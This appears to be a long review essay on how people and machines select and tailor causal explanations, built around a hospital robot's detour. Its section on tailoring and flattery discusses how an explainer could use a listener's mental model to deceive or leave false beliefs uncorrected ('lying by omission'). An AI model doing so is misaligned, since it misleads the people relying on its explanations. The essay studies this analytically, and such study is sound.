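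In her experiments, Lombrozo told participants how common each disease was. When one disease and a pair of diseases were equally likely to explain a patient's symptoms, most people chose the single disease. A majority chose the pair only when it was ten times as likely. The preference for a single disease disappeared when participants learned the exact probability of each explanation, which suggests that people rely on simplicity when they are unsure of the probabilities.

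An explanation's simplicity can be measured by counting all its causes or only those it leaves unexplained. Suppose insomnia and a poor appetite cause a person's fatigue and weight loss. Adding depression as the cause of both the insomnia and the poor appetite raises the total from two causes to three, but reduces the number of unexplained causes from two to one. Later experiments found that people favour explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and found no sign that they favour fewer causes overall.

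A 2017 study of real explanations had a very different result. Researchers took 24 answers to eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations, and had 235 people rate the answers. Answers with more separate starting causes got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64). For six questions, the researchers then prepared two explanations that cited different causes and a third that combined them, and tested these on 90 people. The combined version beat the other two taken together on all six questions, and it was significantly better than the stronger of the two on three. It was also longer and more detailed, so the extra causes may not fully explain its advantage.

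The two sets of results can be reconciled because the tasks differed. Lombrozo's participants had to work out what was wrong with a patient, and every extra disease made an explanation less likely to be true. People rating the forum answers could take the causes for granted, so extra causes made the outcome seem more inevitable. A robot with a good log is closer to the second situation, since the log records what made it turn. But the forum questions were about large matters, and in the second experiment participants expected several causes before they read anything. The nurse may well expect only one cause for a single detour.

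### Causes and probabilities

A machine that quotes a statistic instead of choosing among causes would not satisfy the nurse. The fact that the robot takes the long corridor on one trip in ten does not give a cause for today's detour. Josephson and Josephson give the example of a bag of red balls. If someone draws a ball and asks why it is red, it does not help to hear that all the balls in the bag are red. A better answer is that someone painted it red. The statistic does explain why the person drew a red ball, because the bag held no other kind.

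McClure found that people judge explanations more by whether they are useful and relevant than by how probable they are. For example, oxygen certainly contributed to the Challenger explosion, while the faulty seal was only a likely cause, but the seal is still the better explanation. According to Hilton, this is because the listener already knows about the oxygen. Probabilities are still worth giving when the nurse asks a different question, such as whether the robot will do the same thing tomorrow.

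### What listeners infer from the choice

Because people choose causes in regular ways, listeners can learn something from which cause a speaker names. In an example from *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg), Suzy must pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and she is good at only one of them. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Most listeners would guess that anatomy was her weak subject, since people tend to name the abnormal cause when an outcome needs both causes.

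Kirfel and colleagues tested such inferences in two experiments. Some participants watched two balls roll towards barriers. One barrier let balls through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Both balls got through, and a third ball then went through a gate. Others watched an animated version of the motion-detector story. In the first experiment, with 154 people, 89 per cent named the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes, and 32 per cent did so when either was enough.

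They then learned which cause a fictional participant called Ben had named, and judged whether it was the normal or the abnormal one. On a scale where 100 meant certainly abnormal, the average answer was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41, a weak lean toward normal, when either was enough.

The second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome had needed both causes. On a scale where 100 meant that it certainly had, they averaged 74 if Ben had named the abnormal cause and 27 if he had named the normal one. When they chose explanations themselves, 87 per cent had named the abnormal cause if the outcome needed both, and 33 per cent if either was enough. If both structures are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns these figures into a probability of 0.87/(0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73, that the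 outcome needed both, which is very close to the average rating of 74. For the normal cause, Kirfel and colleagues give a prediction of 0.275, apparently by mistake. The same percentages give 0.13/(0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, so participants were more cautious than Bayes' rule predicts.

If the robot's screen mentions the bed, the nurse can infer that the short corridor is usually clear. If it mentions only the rule against waiting, the nurse may think that the rule is new, or that the robot would have gone round even without a bed. Both messages are true, but the second is likely to mislead. We can't tell from the experiments how far this applies to machines, because Ben was presented as a person. Listeners seemed to interpret what he chose to say by what they would have said, and they may not assume that a robot chooses in the same way.

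### How machines select

Many tools that explain a classifier's output score each input feature by how much it moved that output, then display the features with the largest scores. These tools also select an explanation, but by the size of each feature's effect rather than by any of the criteria people use. If the rule against waiting adds a large penalty to a blocked route, the rule could top the list for every detour. Some tools, such as SHAP, measure each feature against an average case, which partly accounts for what is common but not for what the rules allow.

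In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to select features more as a person would. Their participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI system that highlighted the words behind its prediction. People first indicated which words they considered relevant in a small sample of reviews. A second model then predicted which words they would consider relevant in other reviews, and the explanations prioritised those words. In one experiment, with 118 people, participants supplied this input themselves, either by picking words freely or by criticising the system's explanations. In the other, with 161 people, the input came from a panel of similar users.

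Compared with unselected explanations, the selective ones consistently made people feel that they understood the model better. There was also evidence that they improved decisions and made people less likely to follow the system when it was wrong. Giving their own input led participants to rate the system as more useful but increased their workload. Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefits to the chance to give input rather than to the selection itself.

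The drop in over-reliance is the most interesting result, because this kind of selection could easily have increased it. If a model relies on an irrelevant word, an explanation that plays down irrelevant words may hide the mistake. Perhaps over-reliance dropped because wrong predictions had fewer sensible words to support them, and participants noticed. The two experiments tested only selection by relevance, though the framework also allows for selection by abnormality or by what someone could change.

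Later work uses language models to select the causes. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) describes a system that explains predictions about students' performance, using prompts based on eight theories of explanation. One prompt asks for abnormal conditions, and another applies Hilton's idea that an explainer should leave out causes the listener already knows. Experts and GPT-4o scored how well the language models followed the instructions, and the average scores for these two prompts were mostly above 0.9 out of 1. These scores show only that the models can follow the theories. The other tests covered readability, students' preferences and whether acting on the advice would improve simulated performance, but not whether students understood the prediction.

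The prompts in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which uses the same system, give the language model only the features that a conventional explanation tool has already picked as most important. An abnormal feature with a small score may never reach the model, so the human criteria can only reorder features that the tool selected by a different criterion.

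*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compares short explanations, which give only the features that distinguish two cases, with complete ones, which describe every relevant feature. It hypothesizes that people will value an explanation more when the selected features fit what they already believe. If so, the same selection could suit one user and not another, and people might prefer explanations that give them the least new information.

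## How do people fit an explanation to the listener?

A porter who knew why the robot had taken the long corridor would give different true answers to different listeners, depending on what each didn't already know. The porter would probably tell the nurse at the desk that a bed is blocking the short corridor. An engineer who had just squeezed past the bed would already know that, so the porter would more likely mention the rule against waiting.

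### Leaving out what the listener knows

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a few maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, for example, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, applies the maxims to explanations, so an explanation should be informative, relevant, clear and likely to be true.

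Hilton also treats every why-question as contrastive, so conditions common to the fact and the foil stay in the background. The maxims exclude further causes that the contrast alone would leave in. The sampling model gives the bed a causal strength of 0.99 whoever is asking, but on Hilton's account, once the listener has seen the bed, the explainer should instead mention a weaker cause that the listener doesn't know about. A program therefore needs to estimate what the listener knows as well as rank the causes.

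It also needs to know whether the listener is asking about one event or a general tendency. Suppose Paul helps Linda today. He helps nearly everyone, and nearly everyone helps Linda, but he has hardly ever helped her before. In experiments of this type, people mostly attribute the help to something about the occasion. They would probably still call Paul a helpful person, but that does not explain why he helped Linda today. Similarly, telling the nurse that the robot is cautious around obstacles describes the robot but does not explain the detour.

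### Checking that the listener has understood

An explainer often has only a rough idea of what the listener knows. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how two people in conversation cope with this by relying on their common ground, meaning what they both know and know that they both know. Adding to this common ground is called "grounding".

Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives some evidence of having understood it. In a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". According to Clark and Brennan, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it.

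People stop explaining when both speaker and listener believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. They usually look for positive evidence of understanding, not just a lack of complaints. The listener may nod or say "uh huh", respond in a way that makes sense only if the message got through, or keep paying attention. If the nurse reads about the bed and goes to move it, that is good evidence. A robot that displays a message and records it as delivered has completed only the presentation phase, and has no evidence that the nurse even looked at the screen.

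Grounding gives explainers a second reason to be brief. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the combined work of speaker and listener, not just the speaker's. Offering a rough version and letting the listener ask about it can take less effort overall than composing a perfect one. In one experiment, a speaker identified an abstract figure as the person ice skating "that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the listener to object. A short answer about the bed can work the same way even if the robot cannot determine whether it is sufficient, but only if the nurse can easily ask for more.

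### Working out together what needs explaining

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, build a theory of explanation on ideas similar to those in Clark and Brennan's general theory of conversation. They find three faults in research on explainable AI. This research treats the explainee as a passive receiver. When it adapts explanations, it tends to fit them to fixed traits such as expertise, and neglects how the person's understanding changes during the explanation. It also assumes that someone can identify the gap in the explainee's knowledge before the conversation starts.

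In one framework drawn from linguistics and psychology, explainer and explainee work out together what needs explaining, which makes it a "moving target". For example, a nurse who learns about the bed may then wonder why the robot did not call a porter. The explainer has to keep checking what the explainee understands ("monitoring") and adjust the help to match ("scaffolding"), while the explainee steers with questions and other cues. Researchers still need to test whether people learn more from a machine that explains in this way.

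People fit explanations to their listeners imperfectly, according to an interview study by Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*. Nine students each learned Quarto, a two-player strategy game, and explained it to another person without the game in front of them. The researchers interviewed the explainers before and after the explanation. They also played back selected moments on video and asked what the listener had known and needed at each point.

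The explainers' vague assumptions became firm beliefs as the listeners asked questions and made comments. Before the meeting, the explainers made 107 coded remarks expecting listeners to care about things like strategy, challenge and the fun of winning, and 58 expecting them to care about things like pieces and rules. At the start of the explanation, 25 of 27 remarks about the listener's interests concerned things like pieces and rules. The interviewers may have caused part of this shift, because they asked about interests beforehand but about "knowledge needs" during the video.

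Explainers often failed to anticipate the listener's interest in strategy and purpose until the listener brought it up. They repeatedly said they had been too busy explaining to attend to the listener, and many noticed gaps in the listener's knowledge only when they watched the video. Some had stopped explaining despite such gaps. They generally felt that no more was necessary, because some details mattered little and others were easier to learn by playing. The grounding criterion would predict this. The study is small, though, and it recorded what explainers believed about their listeners rather than what the listeners knew.

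### Model reconciliation

Researchers in AI planning, which develops programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal, have described part of how to fit an explanation to a listener mathematically. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticized planning programs for explaining plans entirely in terms of their own model of the task, and called this a soliloquy. A person with a different model may find such an explanation useless. In model reconciliation, the program instead corrects the person's model until the plan makes sense in it.

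A planning model M contains a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in M, which is infinite if π does not reach the goal. Let B(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot has a model R, and the human has a model H of the robot's task. The robot's plan is the best one in its own model:

C(π, R) = B(R).

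The plan calls for an explanation if it is not the best one in the human's model:

C(π, H) > B(H).

An explanation is a set E of changes to H, each of which brings H into line with R. It is complete if the plan is the best one in the changed model:

C(π, H + E) = B(H + E).

The smallest set that achieves this is the "minimally complete explanation".

Suppose the robot could also reach the ward through a courtyard, besides the two corridors. The nurse knows that the courtyard door is locked today, but does not know that a bed blocks the short corridor or that a lift in another wing is out of order.

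| Route | Robot's model | Nurse's model | Nurse's model after hearing about the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | Blocked | 2 minutes | Blocked |
| Courtyard | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Long corridor | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

In the nurse's model, the plan costs 5 and the lowest-cost plan costs 2, so the detour looks like a mistake. Once the nurse knows about the bed, the lowest cost is also 5. The bed alone is therefore the minimally complete explanation. The models also differ on the lift, but mentioning it would not change how the nurse judges the plan.

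To find the smallest set of changes, the program starts from H and tries one change at a time, then combinations, until the plan comes out best. This can take a long time because each attempt involves solving a planning problem. The program does not have to guess the foil, though, because a complete explanation shows that the plan is at least as good as every alternative in the human's model. If the human names a foil, the explanation can be shorter.

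A minimal explanation can fail when the person learns more. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. Someone who knows none of this sees no point in the tucking until they are told that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. If they later learn that it must also crouch, the plan looks wrong again, because they expect a separate crouching step. A "monotonic" explanation prevents this, because no further truth about the robot's model can undo it. Here, it tells the person that tucking makes the robot crouch and that the robot must crouch to move.

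Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in two small studies, set in a damaged building where the robot's map differed from the human's. In the first, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on a teammate's map. Most of the 12 people who were not told to be brief passed on every difference between the maps. The ten who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can give minimally complete explanations, but they may not do so without a reason to be brief.

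In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's plans were the best available or merely workable. They gained points for correct answers, with a small penalty for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly, but the study had no comparison group without access to explanations, and the program knew exactly which map each participant had. Participants still asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the plan was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the fact that people are not the perfect planners assumed in the mathematics.

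*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations generally need the best plan, and points out that no procedure can always find an optimal plan for systems that combine continuous and discrete change. The nurse may be satisfied to learn that the detour was reasonable.

### Where the human's model comes from

The original paper assumed that the robot had the human's model. A robot in a hospital would have to estimate it, and could easily get it wrong. Suppose the nurse believes the courtyard door is open, which would make that route 3 minutes long, but the robot assumes the nurse knows it is locked. The robot therefore mentions only the bed, and the nurse wonders why it did not come through the courtyard. The robot cannot tell that its explanation failed unless it asks or the nurse says so. The opposite mistake, telling the nurse something they already know,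 is milder, although Sreedharan and colleagues warn that it can annoy people and reduce their trust.

They describe several ways for a robot to explain a plan without knowing the person's model. The robot can list the facts it is unsure the person knows. With k such facts, there are 2ᵏ possible models, and the robot can look for one explanation that works in all of them. For the nurse, that would mean mentioning both the bed and the locked door. The robot can instead first ask whether the nurse knows about the door, and give a shorter explanation if so. It can also learn from other users which messages make a plan understandable, or assume that the person has a simplified version of its own model.

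*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to assume a robot that assists people already knows the user's model, since users would find it cumbersome to supply everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own records.

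All of these methods treat the robot's model as the correct one. If the nurse saw someone move the bed five minutes ago, the robot's explanation would replace the nurse's true belief with a false one. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which the user can also correct the agent's model or suggest changes to its plan. Joint construction seems to require this, because otherwise only the human can learn from the exchange.

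### Do language models check for understanding?

A language model can ask a question or rephrase an answer without anyone having to write out a planning model, but early chatbots seldom asked questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared how often people and language models used grounding acts (follow-up questions, acknowledgements and requests for clarification) at the same points in existing conversations. In one set of conversations, GPT-3.5 made 84.8 per cent fewer requests for clarification than people did. GPT-4 also used significantly fewer grounding acts than people in the conversations on which it was tested.

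*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a more demanding test. A "helper" sees a target pattern of four pieces and guides a "worker", who must find them among 24 similar pieces and arrange them. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1 by text chat. Half played the helper and half the worker. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

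Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly with the shared view. They did not get more accurate from one puzzle to the next, although the same pieces kept coming up. In earlier experiments, pairs of people who lost the shared view asked for more clarification and described things in more detail. The pairs with GPT-4.1 instead made fewer clarifications and repairs when the helper could not see the worker's progress. The reason may be how GPT-4.1 responded to workers. In the chat logs, when a worker asked whether a piece was right, GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the worker's progress, then went on to the next piece. It also sometimes failed to update its assumptions after a correction.

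Participants did much of what adapting there was. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers, and some participants began to do the same. It kept repeating long descriptions that participants had shortened to a word or two. The study did not include pairs of humans, so it relies for comparison on older experiments, many of which used speech rather than text. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best current models, and Poelitz and colleagues expect newer ones to behave differently.

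In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested how well the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 works as an explainer. Their analysis covered 277 people, who spent up to 15 minutes learning from the model about Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. They instructed the model only to explain the topic to some participants, while for others they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both.

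With the fuller instructions, the model tested people's prior knowledge more often and asked more questions to check their understanding. Participants sent it an average of 9.3 messages, up from 8.2, and talked with it for about a minute longer. This seemed to improve understanding in some cases, but the model monitored and adapted inconsistently, and it tended to lapse into monologues under both sets of instructions. It can evidently ask checking questions when told to, but it used the answers less reliably. The topics were general knowledge, whereas a model that explains its own decisions, or a robot's, must also be faithful to what happened.

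### Tailoring and flattery

An explainer that knows what the listener believes could use that knowledge to say whatever the listener will accept. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and show how a program can use the same models of people to deceive them. They see a problem even in the question about the courtyard door. A robot that asks what a person knows so it can say less is exploiting gaps in that person's knowledge, which they say could count as "lying by omission".

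One safeguard in model reconciliation is that every change to the human's model must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot cannot invent a bed. But the procedure stops as soon as the plan looks best to the human, even if the human's reason is wrong. If the nurse wrongly believes that cleaners have closed the short corridor, the detour already looks best in the nurse's model, and the minimally complete explanation is to say nothing. The nurse's false belief then goes uncorrected, and nobody moves the bed.

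A monotonic explanation would prevent this. If the nurse later learned that there were no cleaners, the short corridor would seem open and the detour would look like a mistake, so the robot has to mention the bed now. This suggests a workable way to distinguish tailoring from flattery. The explainer may choose words and a starting point to suit the listener, and leave out what the listener knows, but the explanation should still be valid if the listener learns everything else the explainer knows.

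A language model that tailors its explanations freely has no such rule built in. In the puzzle study, people tried to resolve ambiguities and correct mistakes, whereas GPT-4.1 more readily accepted what people told it. An explainer with the same habit could easily leave a listener's mistake uncorrected, although the habit is not flattery.

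## Do people explain a machine's actions as they explain a person's?

If a colleague had taken the long corridor, the porter would probably say that the colleague wanted to get to the ward and thought the short way was blocked. The porter could describe the robot in the same terms. Experiments can test whether people do explain machines this way, but whether machines should explain themselves this way also depends on what goes on inside them.

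### Malle's theory of behaviour explanation

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people explain behaviour differently depending on whether they think it was intentional. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) summarises Malle and Joshua Knobe's finding that people call an action intentional only if they think the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the skill to do so, and was aware of what it was doing.

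People explain unintentional behaviour simply by its causes. For intentional behaviour, they have three other kinds of explanation to choose from.

| Kind of explanation | What it cites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whatever produced the unintentional behaviour | The robot hit the door frame because its wheel slipped on a wet floor. |
| Reason | The agent's beliefs, desires or valuings (likes and dislikes) | The robot took the long corridor because it wanted to reach the ward and believed that a bed was blocking the short one. |
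| Causal history of reasons | Background factors that led the agent to have its reasons | The robot took the long corridor because its engineers had programmed it to avoid obstacles. |
| Enabling factor | Whatever made it possible for the agent to succeed | The robot managed to reach the ward by the long corridor because its battery was full. |

Miller sets out two assumptions behind a reason explanation. The first, subjectivity, is that the agent acted on its own view of the situation. Even if a porter had already moved the bed, the robot's outdated belief would still explain the detour. The second, rationality, is that the agent's beliefs and desires gave it grounds for acting as it did.

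An explanation that gives the causal history of a reason needs neither assumption. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. She might have thought that he broke the window and so she should punish him, but she would not have thought that she should punish him because she is a tyrant. Her tyrannical personality may well have led her to punish him, but it was not her reason. Miller notes that explanations of this kind can make an agent look less rational and less in control.

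People also choose which reasons to give. They tend to mention desires before beliefs and to leave out beliefs the listener can already work out. The nurse presumably knows the robot is trying to deliver medicine, so here the belief about the bed is more useful than the desire.

### Dennett's three stances

Malle describes how people explain behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how they predict it. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, that a person can use to predict a chess computer's moves.

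A person taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works best for breakdowns. A technician who finds that the delivery robot's battery is dead can predict that the robot will not leave the pharmacy. But nobody could predict a computer's chess move by tracing every current through its circuits.

The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes each part will do its job. An engineer who has read the robot's route-planning code can predict the detour from the rule against waiting. The prediction fails if a part is broken, and the method is impractical if the program is too complex to follow. Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex to predict this way in 1971.

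A person taking the intentional stance asks what goals and information the machine has, then predicts that it will do whatever is most reasonable given both. The nurse can predict the detour this way without seeing any code. The stance works best when a machine is well designed for its goal but too complicated to predict by other means. It fails when the design is poor, because the machine may then do something unreasonable.

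People can switch between the stances as their needs change. Dennett recommends the intentional stance to someone playing against a computer, the design stance to someone redesigning it, and the physical stance to someone repairing it. The nurse is in much the same position as the opponent, but wants the robot to succeed.

The intentional stance can also hide faults. Dennett observes that when someone behaves unexpectedly, people first suppose that the person lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later doubt the person's rationality. If a software fault sent the robot down the long corridor, the nurse might well assume that the robot had detected something in the short one.

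Dennett thinks it does not matter whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs, since the predictions are the same if we speak of stored information instead. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wants a stricter test. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations. Saying that it wants food shows what these behaviours have in common, which a description of its physiology is unlikely to do. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees adds little, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. The delivery robot falls somewhere between the two. It will use either corridor, or the courtyard if the door is open, to reach the same ward.

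### Experiments with people, robots and cars

Maartje de Graaf and Malle directly compared people's views of human and robot behaviour. According to *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), which reuses some of their materials, participants read a list of behaviours and rated how intentional, desirable and surprising each one was. Some participants read that a person had performed the behaviours, and others that a robot had. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that de Graaf and Malle later analysed how people explained such behaviours, and found that people gave similar explanations for human and robot behaviour.

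Thellman and colleagues did a similar experiment with 90 Swedish university students. The students saw pictures of eight events in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a woman in one group's pictures and a humanoid robot in the other's. The students rated how intentional each event was and how plausible each of seven kinds of cause was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The causes included a conscious goal and a disposition.

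Average ratings of intentionality were almost identical, at 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Plausibility ratings did not differ significantly in 46 of 58 comparisons, by the paper's count (seven causes for each of eight events would make 56). Most of the differences concerned goals and dispositions. In five of the eight events, students found a disposition a less plausible cause for the robot than for the person, perhaps because the Swedish word they read can also mean "personality trait". They found a conscious goal an implausible reason for burning the cake, but somewhat less so for the robot (2.3) than for the person (1.4).

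The result of 46 out of 58 is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. With about 45 people in each group, a difference smaller than roughly 0.4 standard deviations could not have reached significance. Some captions also assumed part of the answer. For example, anyone who accepts that "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" has already accepted that Ellis can lie.

A larger study let people explain behaviour in their own words. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic, drawn from 14 scenarios. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road. Half of the participants read that the blue car was a "self-driving car", and half that it was a "car". They described what the car did, then explained it by its goal, by what had influenced it, and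 by what changes to the scenario would have made it act differently. Even when participants only had to describe the car's actions, 38 per cent of the descriptions contained phrases that Gyevnar and colleagues took as signs of purpose, such as "wait to" and "in order to".

Another 382 people then rated the explanations. Those written about goals or influences got slightly higher quality ratings than the counterfactual ones. Raters judged an explanation better and more trustworthy if they thought it mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever type of explanation the writer had been asked for. This perception was the best predictor of both ratings. Whether the writer had read "car" or "self-driving car" made no detectable difference, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference by about 50 to 1.

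This is good evidence that people readily describe self-driving cars in terms of purpose, but weaker evidence that purposes make the best explanations, because explanations written about influences did as well as those about goals. The writers also knew where the car was going and the raters did not, so explanations that mentioned the goal may have done well because they told the raters something new. The questions to raters always referred to a self-driving car, so the study did not test whether listeners want different explanations for human drivers.

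People seem to leave some parts of human psychology out of their explanations of robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined the explanations people expect from robots. Most explanations that treated the robot as humanlike referred to what it perceived, wanted or thought, and very few referred to what it felt or chose. Only two explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This is compatible with the contrastive theory, because people often leave the alternative (the foil) unstated.

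Most of the evidence on language models concerns what people attribute to them rather than how people explain their particular actions. A 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users attributed more. This suggests that people may attribute feelings to chatbots more readily than to robots.

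### Agents with and without beliefs inside

For some machines, a reason explanation can be a literal report. Winikoff's coffee-fetching program is a BDI agent, built on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. If the delivery robot were one too, its beliefs would be stored facts, including that a bed is in the short corridor, and its desires would be its goals, such as delivering the medicine. It would have a library of plans, each with conditions for using it. The robot would update its beliefs from its sensors and look for a plan that served its goal and whose conditions were met. It would then commit to that plan, which would become its intention.

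The program would explain the detour by looking up the goal and beliefs that led it to choose the plan. The explanation "I wanted to deliver the medicine and believed that a bed was blocking the short corridor" would be faithful because the goal and the belief are both in the program and affected its choice. The same records could help the robot tell a planned turn from a skid. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, argue that a robot needs to make this distinction because people expect reasons for intentional actions and causes for accidents.

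The robot's beliefs may still need translating, because robots perceive the world differently from people. Thellman and de Graaf point out that a robot has to refer to objects in terms people can recognise. If the robot has stored only an obstacle of a certain size at certain coordinates, the nurse will not understand that description, but calling the obstacle a bed goes beyond what the robot detected. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) similarly warns that explanations based on a robot's internal states often do not account for the difference between its view and the user's.

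Suppose engineers replace the planner with a neural network that has learned by trial and error to turn camera images into wheel movements. The robot still takes the long corridor when a bed is in the way, but the network may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief about a bed. It might be reacting to a shadow on the floor. In that case, "It believed that a bed was in the way" would be false as an account of what caused the turn, though it might still help the nurse predict what the robot will do, at least until a different object casts the same shadow.

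Language-model agents are harder to classify. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical theories of belief and desire imply that such agents can have both. These agents store information and plans in English, which people can use to reason about their behaviour. Someone who thinks that beliefs require an internal organisation like a human's can reject the conclusion.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) leaves the internal question open and tests whether a model's outputs fit together as if one set of beliefs lay behind them. Early language models often behaved too incoherently for talk of beliefs to be useful, but attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well. Such coherence is close to the unity Bennett asks for. However, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model's beliefs depend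 far more on context than those of people or animals, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A reason that correctly explains what a model did in one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in the next.

### Should machines explain themselves by reasons?

Thellman and de Graaf think robots should explain their intentional actions by giving reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires. They argue that because people readily use this language about robots, people will probably be comfortable when robots use it about themselves.

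The experiments support the claim that people use this language about robots and cars. But the argument also depends on people understanding a machine better when it explains itself in the terms they would use, and there is little evidence for that. Gyevnar and colleagues measured how satisfying people found the explanations, and say it is still unknown whether explaining a car's actions by their purpose helps people predict what it will do. The stated reasons must also be true of the machine, which is easy to check in a BDI agent and much harder in a neural network.

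The main objection to reason explanations is that they encourage people to attribute minds to machines that have none. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts. Oversleeping may explain why a person missed a lecture without being their reason for missing it. A robot's programming and surroundings can likewise explain its behaviour without showing that it acted for a reason.

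False attributions can also affect how people treat a machine. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper. While Pepper looked away, the person moved a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent of participants explained Pepper's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have such beliefs about other minds. In a later negotiation task, the participants who had attributed this belief to Pepper were less willing to accept unfair offers from it.

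Defenders can reply that a reason explanation need not imply that the machine feels anything. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) describes Gray and colleagues' finding that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel things). The nurse only needs to attribute a goal and some information to the robot, which is a matter of agency. Datteri (2025) points out that on Dennett's account, people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without believing that those beliefs exist. Few human–robot interaction studies have set out to test whether people do believe the robot has them.

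I think this reply refutes the claim that reason explanations are always false, but it does not show that listeners will attribute only agency to the machine.

 

Neutral wording might help people predict a robot's actions. "The robot took the long corridor to reach the ward, because its sensors had detected something in the short one" gives the goal and the information without the word "believed". By Dennett's reasoning, it supports the same predictions as a sentence that uses the word.

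Machines would not prevent false attributions by withholding reasons either, because people supply their own. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch write that people imagine hidden risks and bad intentions when a person or a robot makes an overly generous offer, such as a cookie plus two dollars, without explaining it well enough. In earlier studies, the robot justified the offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun and colleagues consider this implausible for a robot, so a machine has to give reasons that a machine could have.

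Gyevnar and colleagues raise a different worry, that after an accident a company could draw attention away from its designers' responsibility by describing what the car "wanted". Giving the causal history of the car's reasons helps because it includes the designers' part. If a patient waited too long for medicine, the explanation to the nurse should mention both the bed and the fact that someone had programmed the robot never to wait for a bed to move.

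## Can an agent's behaviour explain itself?

A nurse who watches the robot can often tell where it is going before anyone gives a reason. If it turns into a passage that leads only to the ward, it is presumably going there. The nurse is using goal inference, which means working out an agent's goal from its actions by assuming that it acts efficiently. Roboticists have borrowed this idea from psychology to plan movements that reveal a robot's goal early, so that people nearby may not need an explanation in words.

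### How infants read goals

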